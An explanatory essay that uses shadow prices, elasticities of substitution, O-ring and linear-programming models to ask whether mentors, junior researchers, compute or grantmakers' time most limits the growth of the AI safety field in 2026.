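# Complementary inputs and shadow prices: how to tell which input holds back a research field

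## What a research field uses, and what it means for one input to bind

A research field uses people's time, equipment and money, which economists call inputs, to produce results such as papers, tools, tests and policies. Inputs work together, so the value of adding one depends on how much of the others the field already has. For example, a laboratory full of students gains little from another student if nobody is free to supervise the newcomer. Economists call the gain from one more unit of a limited input its shadow price, whether or not anyone sells the input. Funders, employers and people choosing a career all rely on rough guesses at shadow prices, because adding more of an already plentiful input changes very little.

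AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, shows how hard it can be to guess which input binds. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time". MATS runs a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. For MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and heard instead that organisations have too few senior people to supervise the juniors who want to join. MATS had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship and made 126 offers, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

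Taken alone, the funder's remark suggests a shortage of people who can give money away, and the interviews suggest a shortage of experienced researchers. The applicant numbers are harder to interpret. There could be too little money or too few mentors to offer more places, but it could equally be that most applicants are not yet good enough, in which case capable juniors are scarce after all.

### Who does the work and who pays

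Technical researchers in AI safety train models to behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities and study the computations inside them. Others in the field draft policy, advise governments or campaign. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents on technical work and 500 on everything else in September 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He counted 90 technical staff on the safety teams of four AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta), roughly 130 in university groups and 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Non-profits and start-ups employ more than half of the technical total.

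These figures are rough and probably low. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. Readers thought the company numbers were far too small. One noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising the totals for past years, by enough to suggest the technical count was still 50 to 100% short. In May 2026 another commenter extended the growth trend to about 1,400 people, and a Coefficient grantmaker replied that the true number was probably higher. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring from that spring, reports that nobody has published a reliable headcount for 2026.

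Companies pay for their own safety teams, and governments pay for their institutes. Much of the rest depends on philanthropy, above all on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In the summer 2026 estimates of the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), the listed funders expected to give roughly $1.8 billion that year, $1 billion of it from Coefficient, though the figures include some double counting. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen also suspects that some existing donors' fortunes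 depend heavily on AI, so a crash in AI valuations could reduce their giving as well as the new donations.

### The inputs

Junior researchers can run experiments or write analyses within an agenda that someone else has set. They look abundant by headcount. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, more than the entire workforce McAleese counted a year earlier, though the estimate is based on its author's unpublished research.

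Mentors are researchers experienced enough to supervise others. They count as a separate input because they don't just do a junior's job faster. Their supervision makes many juniors' hours productive and, over some years, produces new mentors. Teichman's interviewees said that each senior researcher can take on only so many juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. The employers in BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* were looking for much the same people, who can lead work without close supervision. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort (as of summer 2026), which gives some idea of how much senior attention it takes to train newcomers.

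Computing power, or compute, matters mostly for technical work, where researchers train and probe models on expensive processors. MATS (2026) advertised an autumn 2026 fellowship with a compute budget of $8,000 a month for each fellow, compared with a living stipend of $5,000. The fellowship also covered housing, meals and travel.

Grantmakers' time is a less obvious input, since grantmakers do no research. They look for projects, question the people behind them, check references and recommend a sum. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, they also think up organisations that ought to exist and look for founders. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work for AI safety. The funder bulletin's staff figures for that summer add up to about 110, but they seem to include people who don't investigate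 grants.

Finally, management covers the people who run projects, hire, keep the accounts and lead organisations. It differs from mentoring because it takes different skills. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) argues that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches from outside the field can do the job well. One missing manager can hold up several other people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers.

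Some of these inputs compete for the same people. An experienced researcher could mentor, run a team or move to a funder, and doing one leaves less time for the other two. A grantmaker quoted anonymously in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gave this as a reason to hire young grantmakers, since the loss when a senior person leaves direct work may outweigh the gain. But young grantmakers need supervision, and Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, pointed out in the discussion of his post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a funder can take on only so many early-career staff before it needs more managers.

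Money does not belong on this list because it produces nothing until somebody spends it on one of the inputs above. When Coefficient encourages its grantees to think bigger, the extra dollars go on compute budgets and on salaries high enough to attract strong candidates. The value of an extra dollar therefore depends on what it can buy next and at what price. A researcher can rent more processors within days, but a new mentor takes years to train, and a higher salary may only move an existing one from another employer. Philanthropic money also has to go through a grantmaker before it reaches a researcher. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have moved will usually "just sit in an account for another year".

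He was advertising jobs when he wrote that. MATS, which reports a shortage of mentors, exists to train researchers, and 80,000 Hours, which recommends careers in grantmaking, has Coefficient as its largest funder. Each of these sources has a reason to stress the shortage it is trying to fill, though that doesn't make its report false.

### Marginal products and shadow prices

Suppose a driving school has three instructors, four cars and a long waiting list. Each lesson takes one instructor and one car for an hour. The school's output is the number of lessons it gives per hour. Its production function is the rule that gives the maximum output for any combination of instructors and cars. Here, that maximum is the number of instructors or the number of cars, whichever is smaller. A badly run school will give fewer lessons than this.

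The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. A fourth instructor would add one lesson an hour, but a fifth car would add none because one car is already idle. Slack is the amount of an input left unused under the best available plan, which here is one car.

An instructor's marginal product depends on the number of cars as well as the instructor's skill. Once four instructors are working, all four cars are in use, and a fifth, however skilled, would add nothing until the school got another car. Similarly, even an excellent junior researcher can have a small marginal product on a team whose mentors have no hours left.

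Suppose the school wants to earn as much as it can, and each lesson brings in $50 after fuel. With three instructors and four cars, one more hour of an instructor's time is worth $50 to the school before it pays the instructor. This $50 is the hour's shadow price. A shadow price is the gain in the objective from one more unit of a limited input, when the school makes the best use of it. The shadow price of another hour with a car is zero. Marginal product is measured in lessons, while the shadow price is measured in whatever the school wants to maximize, which here is dollars.

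The shadow price is also different from the wage. If an extra hour of instruction is worth $50 to the school and instructors ask for $30, the school gains by hiring one. The extra hour is still worth $50 when there is no qualified instructor in town, but no market price reflects that value. Much of AI safety also lacks market prices for its inputs. Nobody sells grantmakers' attention by the hour, and mentoring is usually part of a senior researcher's job, so the value of either has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

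### Two senses of "binding"

In the strict sense, a constraint binds if loosening it would raise output. The standard example is a factory line on which every item passes through every machine. The line runs at the speed of its slowest machine, so speeding up any other machine would not raise output, and only the slowest machine has a shadow price above zero.

Some people in AI safety have objected on the field's forums that nothing in their work is like this, because more funding and more talent each get more work done. On their view, calling the field "talent-constrained" can only mean that another unit of talent would add more than another unit of something else, and anyone who claims this should offer evidence for it.

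The objector is largely right about the facts. In 2026 Coefficient found ways to stretch its grantmakers' time, an apparent bottleneck. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs one approval besides the investigator's. Mentors can usually take on one more junior and accept somewhat worse supervision. In Teichman's interviews, the closest thing to a factory limit was bureaucratic headcount rules at some large organisations, which stopped teams from hiring when they clearly had room to grow.

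But shadow prices can exist without hard limits. Only one shadow price is positive on the factory line, while in a research field several are positive at once, and some may be much larger than others. For diagnosis, people therefore need to define the binding constraint comparatively, as the limit whose loosening would raise output most for a given cost.

Cost can reverse the ranking. Suppose the driving school's cars are old, and on bad days two of them are in the garage together. Renting a fifth car would cost $100 and save five lessons a week that the school now cancels. A fourth instructor would cost $1,000 and add thirty lessons a week. The instructor has by far the larger marginal product, but an extra lesson costs $20 with the car and $33 with the instructor, so cars bind in the comparative sense. A sixth car would save fewer lessons, so instructors would soon bind instead. Comparing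 one more mentor with one more junior can mislead in the same way if it leaves out what each would cost to find, train and pay.

The objector also argues that capable people decide where the money goes. If a dollar spent on training researchers did more good than a dollar spent on research itself, they would move money into training until the advantage disappeared. By this argument, the values per dollar should be similar, and loud claims about a single bottleneck deserve suspicion.

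This argument is persuasive for inputs that funders can buy at a going price, such as compute, but weaker where buyers with plenty of money cannot get what they want. Muehlhauser reported in May 2026 that Coefficient routinely ends its hiring rounds with fewer grantmakers than it had planned for. Coefficient also extended an application deadline that year because too few people had applied. The value of another hire can then stay well above the salary, though not necessarily indefinitely, because a funder can raise pay, lower its standards or train people itself. Each of these options has drawbacks, and training is slow.

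Shadow prices also move as supplies change, as they did when the driving school's fourth instructor took its spare car. If Coefficient did hire its grantmakers, they would look for people to start new organisations, and Muehlhauser already names founders as another bottleneck. A claim about what holds a field back therefore needs a date, because a diagnosis that was right in 2024 could be wrong by 2026. In 2024 Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, and in 2026 it was on course for more than $1 billion.

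## How inputs combine: substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

The driving school's fifth car was useless until the school hired another instructor, because a car cannot do an instructor's work. In research, one input can usually replace another to some extent. A team short of processors can spend more staff time designing smaller experiments, and a team short of staff can run a wasteful experiment instead of tuning it first. A shortage of one input does little harm if another can easily replace it, but otherwise it lowers the value of everything else the field has. Economists describe these possibilities with a few standard production functions.

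### Four production functions

An imaginary field has 100 researchers (L, for labour) and 25 units of compute (K, for capital). Its output is Y, and the weight on researchers, a, is 0.5.

Under perfect substitutes, output is a weighted sum of the inputs: Y = aL + (1 − a)K. Output is initially 50 + 12.5 = 62.5. Doubling the number of researchers raises it to 100 + 12.5 = 112.5, an increase of 80%. Each researcher adds half a unit of output however much compute there is, and the original researchers would still produce 50 with no compute.

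The Cobb-Douglas function, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas published in 1928, multiplies the inputs: Y = L^a × K^(1−a). With equal weights, output is the square root of L times K, or √(100 × 25) = 50. Doubling the researchers gives √(200 × 25) = 70.7, which is 41% more. Output falls to zero if either input is missing, but it has no ceiling, because each further doubling of researchers adds another 41%.

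The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function covers both of these cases and everything between them:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and as ρ approaches zero, the function approaches Cobb-Douglas. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced this CES function in 1961, and it is still a standard tool, according to Biddle's *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020).

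If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and raising a number to the power −1 means taking its reciprocal. Output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/25) = 1/(0.005 + 0.02) = 40. Doubling the researchers halves the smaller term, so output rises only 11%, to 1/(0.0025 + 0.02) = 44.4. Doubling compute halves the larger term, so output rises 67%, to 1/(0.005 + 0.01) = 66.7. Even with unlimited researchers, output could never pass 1/0.02 = 50, a quarter more than the field produces now. Output has a ceiling like this whenever σ is below one and only one input grows.

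Finally, as ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ goes to zero and the function becomes Leontief, or fixed proportions, where Y equals the smaller of L and K. The driving school worked this way. In the research example, each researcher now needs exactly one unit of compute, so output is 25 and 75 researchers have nothing to do. Doubling the number of researchers would not raise output.

| Production function | σ | Doubling researchers | Doubling compute | Extra researchers that match one extra unit of compute |
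|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | +80% | +20% | 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | +41% | +41% | 4 |
| CES | 0.5 | +11% | +67% | 16 |
| Leontief | 0 | 0% | +100% | no number is enough |

The last column is the ratio of the two marginal products, and σ describes how fast this ratio moves. As HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* explains, σ is the percentage change in the ratio of the inputs divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their marginal products. With σ at 0.5, a 1% rise in researchers per unit of compute makes a unit of compute about 2% more valuable relative to a researcher. With σ at 2, the same rise makes it only 0.5% more valuable. (John Hicks and Joan Robinson each came up with the measure in the early 1930s. Some authors give ρ the opposite sign, in which case σ = 1/(1 + ρ).)

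Doubling both inputs doubles output in every row of the table, so σ makes no difference to a field whose inputs all grow at the same rate. It matters a great deal when one input grows faster than the rest. That seems closer to the situation in AI safety, because fellowships can turn out new juniors much faster than anyone can turn juniors into mentors.

The raw quantities of inputs, or a ratio such as juniors per mentor, can't show by themselves which input is holding a field back, because the units are arbitrary. If a field has 100 researchers and 25 units of compute, measuring compute in units a quarter of the size would give 100 of each, and the formula would need different weights to describe the same field. Identifying the scarce input requires some idea of what the field would gain from more of each.

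Analysts often assume Cobb-Douglas because it is easy to use and seems to fit the data. But Miller (2008), in *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions*, a survey for the US Congressional Budget Office, reported that the function still fits well in cases where some of its basic assumptions fail, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated a σ of about 2.6 in one version of its model and roughly zero in another, a range that includes most of the cases in the table.

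### Complements that can still replace each other

Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. The marginal product of researchers is the derivative of output, Y, with respect to the number of researchers, L. Its derivative with respect to compute, K, is the cross-partial derivative ∂²Y/∂L∂K, which measures how the marginal product of researchers changes as compute grows. Researchers and compute are complements if this is positive.

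In the Cobb-Douglas version of the imaginary field, one more researcher adds 0.25 units of output. If compute doubles to 50 units, one more researcher adds 0.35, so researchers and compute are complements. They can also replace each other. If 20 of the 100 researchers left, the field could keep its output at 50 by adding 6.25 units of compute, because √(80 × 31.25) is also 50.

These two facts are compatible, because an input can raise the value of another and still make up for losing some of it. They sound contradictory only because everyday language treats "complement" and "substitute" as opposites. The cross-partial describes how the value of researchers changes when compute grows and their number stays the same, while the elasticity of substitution describes how much extra compute would make up for losing some of them.

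For two inputs with constant returns to scale (where doubling both inputs doubles output), an exact formula links the two ideas. HET Website derives it as

σ = (marginal product of L × marginal product of K) / (Y × cross-partial)

In a two-input model of this type, the cross-partial can be zero only if σ is infinite, so the inputs are always complements unless they are perfect substitutes. We therefore learn almost nothing about how severe a bottleneck is from knowing that researchers and compute are complements. At the imaginary field's starting point, the cross-partial is practically identical under Cobb-Douglas (0.0050) and when σ is 0.5 (0.0051). Yet doubling the researchers raises output by 41% under Cobb-Douglas and by 11% when σ is 0.5, because a researcher's marginal product starts at 0.25 in the first case and at only 0.08 in the second.

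Many economists also use "complements" more narrowly. Growiec and Muck, writing about CES functions, call inputs "gross complements" when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one, with Cobb-Douglas on the border at σ = 1. Someone who says that mentors and juniors are complements may therefore mean only that a mentor makes juniors more useful, which hardly anybody would dispute. Or they may be making the stronger claim that σ is below one, which needs evidence and implies that adding juniors to a fixed number of mentors can raise output only up to a limit.

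### Inputs that come in lumps

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but many of a research organisation's decisions are large and indivisible, such as whether to open a second office or hire a research director. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) studied firms facing such decisions, using a method that doesn't require smooth functions or the usual assumptions about their curvature.

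The central idea is supermodularity. For two yes-or-no decisions, A and B, a payoff is supermodular if adding A gains at least as much when B is already in place as when it isn't:

payoff(A and B) − payoff(B alone) ≥ payoff(A alone) − payoff(neither)

For smooth functions, two inputs are complements if their cross-partial derivative is never negative. Milgrom and Roberts (1994) give the general version in *Complementarities and Systems*, which covers any number of inputs as long as the options for each can be ranked from less to more. One can check the condition for each pair of inputs separately, holding the others fixed.

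A small lab could buy its own computing cluster, hire an engineer to run one, or do both. After costs, its work is worth 10 a year with neither, 8 with an engineer but no cluster to run, 7 with a cluster but nobody to run it, and 16 with both. Adding an engineer loses 2 when there is no cluster and gains 9 when there is one, so the payoff is supermodular.

If the lab tries one change at a time, it will conclude that neither engineers nor computing is holding it back. Both trials will be accurate, but the lab will miss the gain of 6 from making both changes. This is a problem for the comparative definition of a binding constraint, which ranks inputs by what each would add on its own, because when inputs are lumpy the most valuable addition may be a pair.

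Milgrom and Roberts used this reasoning to explain why foreign companies were often disappointed when they copied single features of Japanese management. In their view, each feature worked well in Japan because the others were there too. Companies that adopted many features at about the same time had more success. This account is an interpretation, without a formal model or a statistical test of the Japanese case, but it explains how a reform can fail when tried alone and still be worth making as part of a larger set of changes.

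Under supermodularity, when one input becomes more attractive, the best plan uses at least as much of every other input as before, and the increases reinforce each other. If mentors became easier to hire, for example, a research organisation would also want more juniors and more compute, which would in turn make it want even more mentors.

This conclusion holds only if adding one input never forces a cut in another. A fixed budget violates this condition because money spent on mentors can't be spent on compute. A fixed pool of experienced people violates it too. A large funder with money to spare might roughly meet the condition for compute, but not for senior staff.

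### When each person's quality multiplies the others'

All the functions so far treat researchers as interchangeable, so two mediocre ones might do the work of one good one. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, dropped this assumption. He named his model after the O-rings in the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components but exploded because the O-rings failed in cold weather.

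In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

Y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α (between zero and one) sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everybody does their task perfectly.

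Because the qualities multiply, small differences compound over a long chain. In a project with ten tasks, workers with a q of 0.95 preserve 60% of the full value (0.95 to the tenth power), and workers with a q of 0.90 preserve 35%. The better team is less than 6% better at each task but produces 72% more. In an example from Kremer, halving the quality of work in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75% even though everyone else works as well as before. The reward for being good at any of the other tasks also falls by 75%, so people have less reason to train for them, and one bottleneck can cause others.

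The cross-partial between colleagues' qualities is also positive. Suppose four researchers, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5, work in pairs. Pairing like with like gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A strong team gains the most from another strong member and will therefore pay the most for one, so people in Kremer's model end up working with others of similar quality.

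One careless member can therefore reduce a small research team's output by far more than their share of the payroll. If five people each handle one step of an experiment and the person who writes the data-processing code gets it wrong, the other four may have wasted their work. It may therefore make sense for a team to leave a job open even when plenty of people apply. A firm whose output was just the sum of what each worker produced would hire almost anyone at a low enough wage, but Kremer points out that for an O-ring firm the right wage for a badly matched worker might even be negative.

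Kremer also uses the model to show that when tasks are done in sequence and a mistake ruins the product, the most reliable workers should do the last tasks, when there is more finished work to lose. His example is Rembrandt, who let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself. In research, this would mean having the most careful person check the final analysis rather than the first draft of the code.

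Kremer's rule that quantity can't replace quality applies within a single production chain. In research, adding a second person can often improve quality, because they can catch the first one's mistakes. If a programmer has a q of 0.8 and a reviewer catches and corrects half of the errors that would ruin the result, the task's q rises to 0.9. Review takes time, though, and it works better for code than for the choice of a research question.

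A weak step also usually harms only its own project. A bad paper wastes the effort that went into it and may mislead some readers, but it doesn't ruin another lab's good paper. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* combines complements and substitutes in one model of why some countries are so much richer than others. Inputs within a production chain are complements, so a problem at any point can cut output substantially. But consumers can easily switch between finished goods, so total output depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy. Research seems similar. A project may be only as good as its weakest step, while most of the field's progress may come from its few best projects. If so, a weak step matters most in a project that would otherwise have been excellent.

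Mentoring fits the O-ring model less well. Kremer contrasts his model with older ones in which abler managers supervise more workers. In those models, the best use of an outstanding researcher might be to direct ten ordinary ones, while in the O-ring model, the same person would work in a small team of equals. Many research groups need both kinds of model, because the older ones describe supervision and Kremer's describes people who work alongside each other on the same product.

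### Nested inputs, or how talent can be abundant and scarce

Some evidence suggests that leading research and supporting it are separate jobs. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* analysed 89,575 self-reports of what scientists had done for papers in four journals between 2003 and 2020. The activities fell into two broad groups. Leading included conceiving, supervising, interpreting and writing, and supporting included collecting data, performing experiments and running analyses. This is a reason not to count every researcher as a unit of the same input, but it doesn't prove that a junior can't do a leader's work, and the papers came from across the sciences rather than from AI safety.

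With three inputs (juniors, mentors and compute), a single σ no longer describes how they combine. Economists have proposed several ways to extend the measure, but according to HET Website, two of the best known can classify the same pair of inputs differently, one as substitutes and the other as complements. A common way around this is to nest CES functions. One function combines two of the inputs into a bundle, and another combines the bundle with the third input, so each level has its own σ.

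Economists have used this to study wages. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a model by Krusell and colleagues in which skilled workers and equipment form a bundle, which then combines with unskilled workers. Equipment prices had been falling for decades, and if equipment and skilled workers are complements, that could explain why employers wanted more skilled workers relative to unskilled ones.

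A natural way to model a research field is to combine juniors and mentors into teams, and then combine teams with compute. Suppose a field has 100 juniors, 25 mentors and 40 units of compute, with equal weights and a σ of 0.5 at both levels. The inner function is the same as before, so the field has 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/25) = 40 units of teams. Output is then 1/(0.5/40 + 0.5/40) = 40. The table below shows how much the field would gain by doubling each input, with 40 units of compute and with 10.

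| Change | Gain with 40 units of compute | Gain with 10 units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling juniors | 5% | 2% |
| Doubling mentors | 25% | 9% |
| Doubling compute | 33% | 67% |

Whether this field is short of talent depends on which people are meant. It has 125 researchers. Doubling that number with the same mix of juniors and mentors would raise output by 33%, the same as doubling compute. If all 125 newcomers were juniors, output would rise by only 6%. An employer looking for a mentor and a junior looking for a job can therefore truthfully give opposite accounts of the same labour market. This is one way to reconcile the MATS interviewees, who saw too few senior people, with the thousands of people who apply for MATS fellowships.

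As the right-hand column shows, even mentors add little when compute is very short, because better teams have too little to work with. One more mentor is still worth as much as 16 more juniors, whether the field has 40 units of compute or 10. So to show that mentors are what the field needs most, it isn't enough to show that they are much scarcer than juniors. One also has to compare mentors with the inputs outside the team.

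The exchange rate stays at 16 juniors per mentor only because of how the nest is built, and a different arrangement can reverse some of the conclusions. Suppose researchers can use compute to run AI systems that do a junior's work. Compute then belongs in a bundle with juniors, which combines with mentors. Suppose also that the field again starts with 100 juniors and 25 mentors, then adds enough compute to do the work of another 100 juniors. If the AI systems are perfect substitutes for juniors and σ between the bundle and mentors is 0.5, the marginal product of a junior falls from 0.08 to 0.025, while that of a mentor rises from 1.28 to 1.58.

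In this arrangement, compute and juniors are no longer complements, because more of one lowers the marginal product of the other. More compute makes mentors scarcer relative to juniors, whereas in the original nest it raised the value of both in the same proportion. Predicting how a large purchase of compute would affect junior researchers therefore requires knowing what the field will use the compute for.

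## How a shadow price is calculated

The production functions above assume that a field makes the best use of its inputs. In practice, somebody has to decide which projects get which inputs, and a new mentor may be most useful if the field drops one project and starts another. A shadow price includes the gain from this reshuffling, so calculating it means solving an optimisation problem.

### The Lagrange multiplier

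Suppose a mentor has 25 hours a week to divide between two teams. The first team produces 6√*a* units of output with *a* hours of help, and the second produces 8√*b* with *b* hours, so each extra hour helps a team less than the one before. The mentor wants to maximise total output, 6√*a* + 8√*b*, subject to *a* + *b* = 25.

Joseph-Louis Lagrange's method, which dates from the eighteenth century, replaces the limit with a charge. Imagine that the mentor has to pay a fee of λ units of output for every hour. The mentor would help each team until another hour there added exactly λ. An extra hour adds 3/√a to the first team's output and 4/√b to the second's, so

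3/√a = λ and 4/√b = λ

The mentor would want to use more than 25 hours if the fee were low, and fewer if it were high. The mentor wants to use exactly 25 hours when the fee is λ = 1, with 9 hours for the first team and 16 for the second. Output is then 18 + 32 = 50.

This fee is the Lagrange multiplier, which is also the shadow price of an hour. If the mentor had H hours, the best possible output would be 10√H, and the derivative of 10√H at H = 25 is 1. A 26th hour would raise output from 50 to 50.99, a gain of slightly less than 1 because the shadow price falls as H rises from 25 to 26.

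The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove that the multiplier equals this derivative in general, as long as the functions are smooth and the best plan changes smoothly with the limit. When the mentor gets a little more time, output can change because there is more time to use and because the mentor may divide the old hours differently. But an hour is already worth the same in both teams, so moving a few minutes between them makes practically no difference. The derivative therefore equals the value of the extra time, which is λ.

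### Kantorovich's machines

Lagrange's method works less well when output is proportional to the inputs and some limits have slack. The best plan then usually lies at a corner, where two or more limits meet, and setting derivatives to zero won't find it. Problems with a linear objective and linear limits are called linear programmes.

In 1938 the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician at Leningrad University, how to distribute raw materials to get the most out of its machines. He recalled in his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, that comparing all the corners was hopeless because even very simple problems had an enormous number of them. He found a practical method that assigned each limit a number, which he called a "resolving multiplier".

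*Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), the English translation of his 1939 booklet on the method, starts with a workshop that has three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. A finished item needs one each of two parts. In a day, a milling machine can make 10 of the first part or 20 of the second, a turret lathe 20 or 30, and the automatic lathe 30 or 80. If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the workshop finishes 77 items a day. If the turret lathes make only the first part, the automatic lathe makes only the second and the milling machines make up the difference, it finishes 86, which is more than 11% higher at no extra cost.

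Kantorovich's figures are enough to work out what each machine is worth. The milling machines make both parts, and making one of the first part takes them as long as making two of the second. The first part must therefore be worth twice as much as the second, which makes it worth 2/3 of an item and the second 1/3. A day on a milling machine is then worth 6.7 items, a day on a turret lathe 13.3 and a day on the automatic lathe 26.7. The values for all seven machines add up to 86.7 items, which is the exact maximum before rounding down. These values come from the mix of machines in this workshop rather than from a market.

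The economist Tjalling Koopmans worked on a similar transport problem in a 1942 memo, without knowing about Kantorovich's work. In his 1975 Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, he identified the resolving multipliers with what Western economists called shadow prices. He shared that year's prize with Kantorovich. By then George Dantzig, who had started from scheduling problems for the US Air Force, had developed the simplex method, which can find the best plan and the shadow prices together.

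### A toy research field

In a made-up example, a research field can run two kinds of project. A supervised team project needs four juniors, one mentor and one unit of compute, and produces 3 units of output. A compute-heavy project needs one mentor and four units of compute but no juniors, and produces 5 units.

| | Juniors | Mentors | Compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team project | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
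| Compute-heavy project | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Available | 120 | 20 | 50 | |

If x is the number of team projects and y the number of compute-heavy ones, the field wants to maximise 3x + 5y, subject to

- juniors: 4x ≤ 120
- mentors: x + y ≤ 20
- compute: x + 4y ≤ 50

Neither x nor y can be negative, but either can be a fraction, since a third of a project could mean one that runs for four months of the year.

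If the field runs only team projects, it uses up its mentors at x = 20 and produces 60. If it runs only compute-heavy ones, it uses up its compute at y = 12.5 and produces 62.5. The best plan mixes the two types and uses up both mentors and compute. Solving x + y = 20 and x + 4y = 50 gives x = 10 and y = 10, for an output of 30 + 50 = 80. This plan occupies 40 juniors and leaves the other 80 idle.

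The most direct way to find a shadow price is to change one limit and solve again. With 21 mentors, the equations give x = 11⅓ and y = 9⅔. Output rises by 7/3 to 82⅓, so a mentor's shadow price is 7/3. Because the field has no spare compute, it uses the new mentor by cutting a third of a compute-heavy project, which frees enough compute for one and a third team projects. The added team projects produce 4 units of output, and the cut loses 5/3.

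With 51 units of compute instead of 50, the field moves a third of a mentor's time from team projects to compute-heavy ones, and output rises by 2/3, which is the shadow price of compute. Adding a 121st junior doesn't change output, so a junior's shadow price is zero.

### The dual problem

There is a way to find all three prices at once. Suppose a company wants to rent all of the field's inputs for a year and will pay in units of output. It offers j for each junior, m for each mentor and c for each unit of compute. The field will refuse if the inputs for any project would earn less in rent than the project would produce. The company wants to pay as little as it can, so it minimises 120j + 20m + 50c, subject to

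- team projects: 4j + m + c ≥ 3
- compute-heavy projects: m + 4c ≥ 5

and no price can be negative. This is the dual of the field's original problem, and its unknowns, the prices, are the dual variables. The cheapest offer the field would accept is j = 0, m = 7/3 and c = 2/3. The company pays 20 × 7/3 + 50 × 2/3 = 80, exactly what the field could produce by itself.

This is no coincidence. According to the strong duality theorem, as *Duality* (2025), a set of Stanford lecture slides, states it, if a linear programme has a best solution then so does its dual, and the two have the same value. The prices also give a quick proof that no plan can beat 80. For any x and y,

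3x + 5y = 7/3 × (x + y) + 2/3 × (x + 4y)

The first bracket is the number of mentors in use, which cannot exceed 20, and the second is the compute in use, which cannot exceed 50. The total therefore cannot exceed 80.

A field can use these prices to judge a new kind of project without solving the whole problem again. Suppose a proposed literature review needs one mentor, eight juniors and no compute, and produces 2.5 units of output. Its inputs are worth only 2⅓ units, because the juniors would otherwise be idle, so the field gains by running it even though it produces less than either existing kind of project. The field should turn down a project that produces 5 units but needs two mentors and one unit of compute, because those inputs are worth 5⅓ units elsewhere. *Duality* describes airlines pricing unusual itineraries by the same logic. An airline should charge at least the sum of the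 shadow prices of the seats the passenger would occupy.

Koopmans expressed this reasoning as conditions that hold at the best plan. Every activity in use breaks even at the shadow prices, and no available activity would make a profit. In the toy field, a team project's inputs are worth 7/3 + 2/3 = 3 and a compute-heavy project's are worth 7/3 + 8/3 = 5, so both break even. The literature review would make a profit, so once someone has thought of it, the old plan is no longer the best one.

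### Idle inputs have a price of zero

Another of Koopmans's conditions is that any input the best plan leaves partly unused has a price of zero. Mathematicians call this complementary slackness, and write it as

shadow price × slack = 0

for every input. Juniors have a slack of 80, so their price has to be zero. Mentors and compute have positive prices, so they can't have any slack. An 81st idle junior would add no more than a second idle car at the driving school.

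A price of zero means that the 41st junior adds nothing. The 40 juniors on team projects still add 17.5 units between them, because without any juniors the field could run only compute-heavy projects and would produce 62.5. People who hear that AI safety doesn't need more juniors can easily conclude that the ones already there contribute little, but that wouldn't follow even if the field needed no more.

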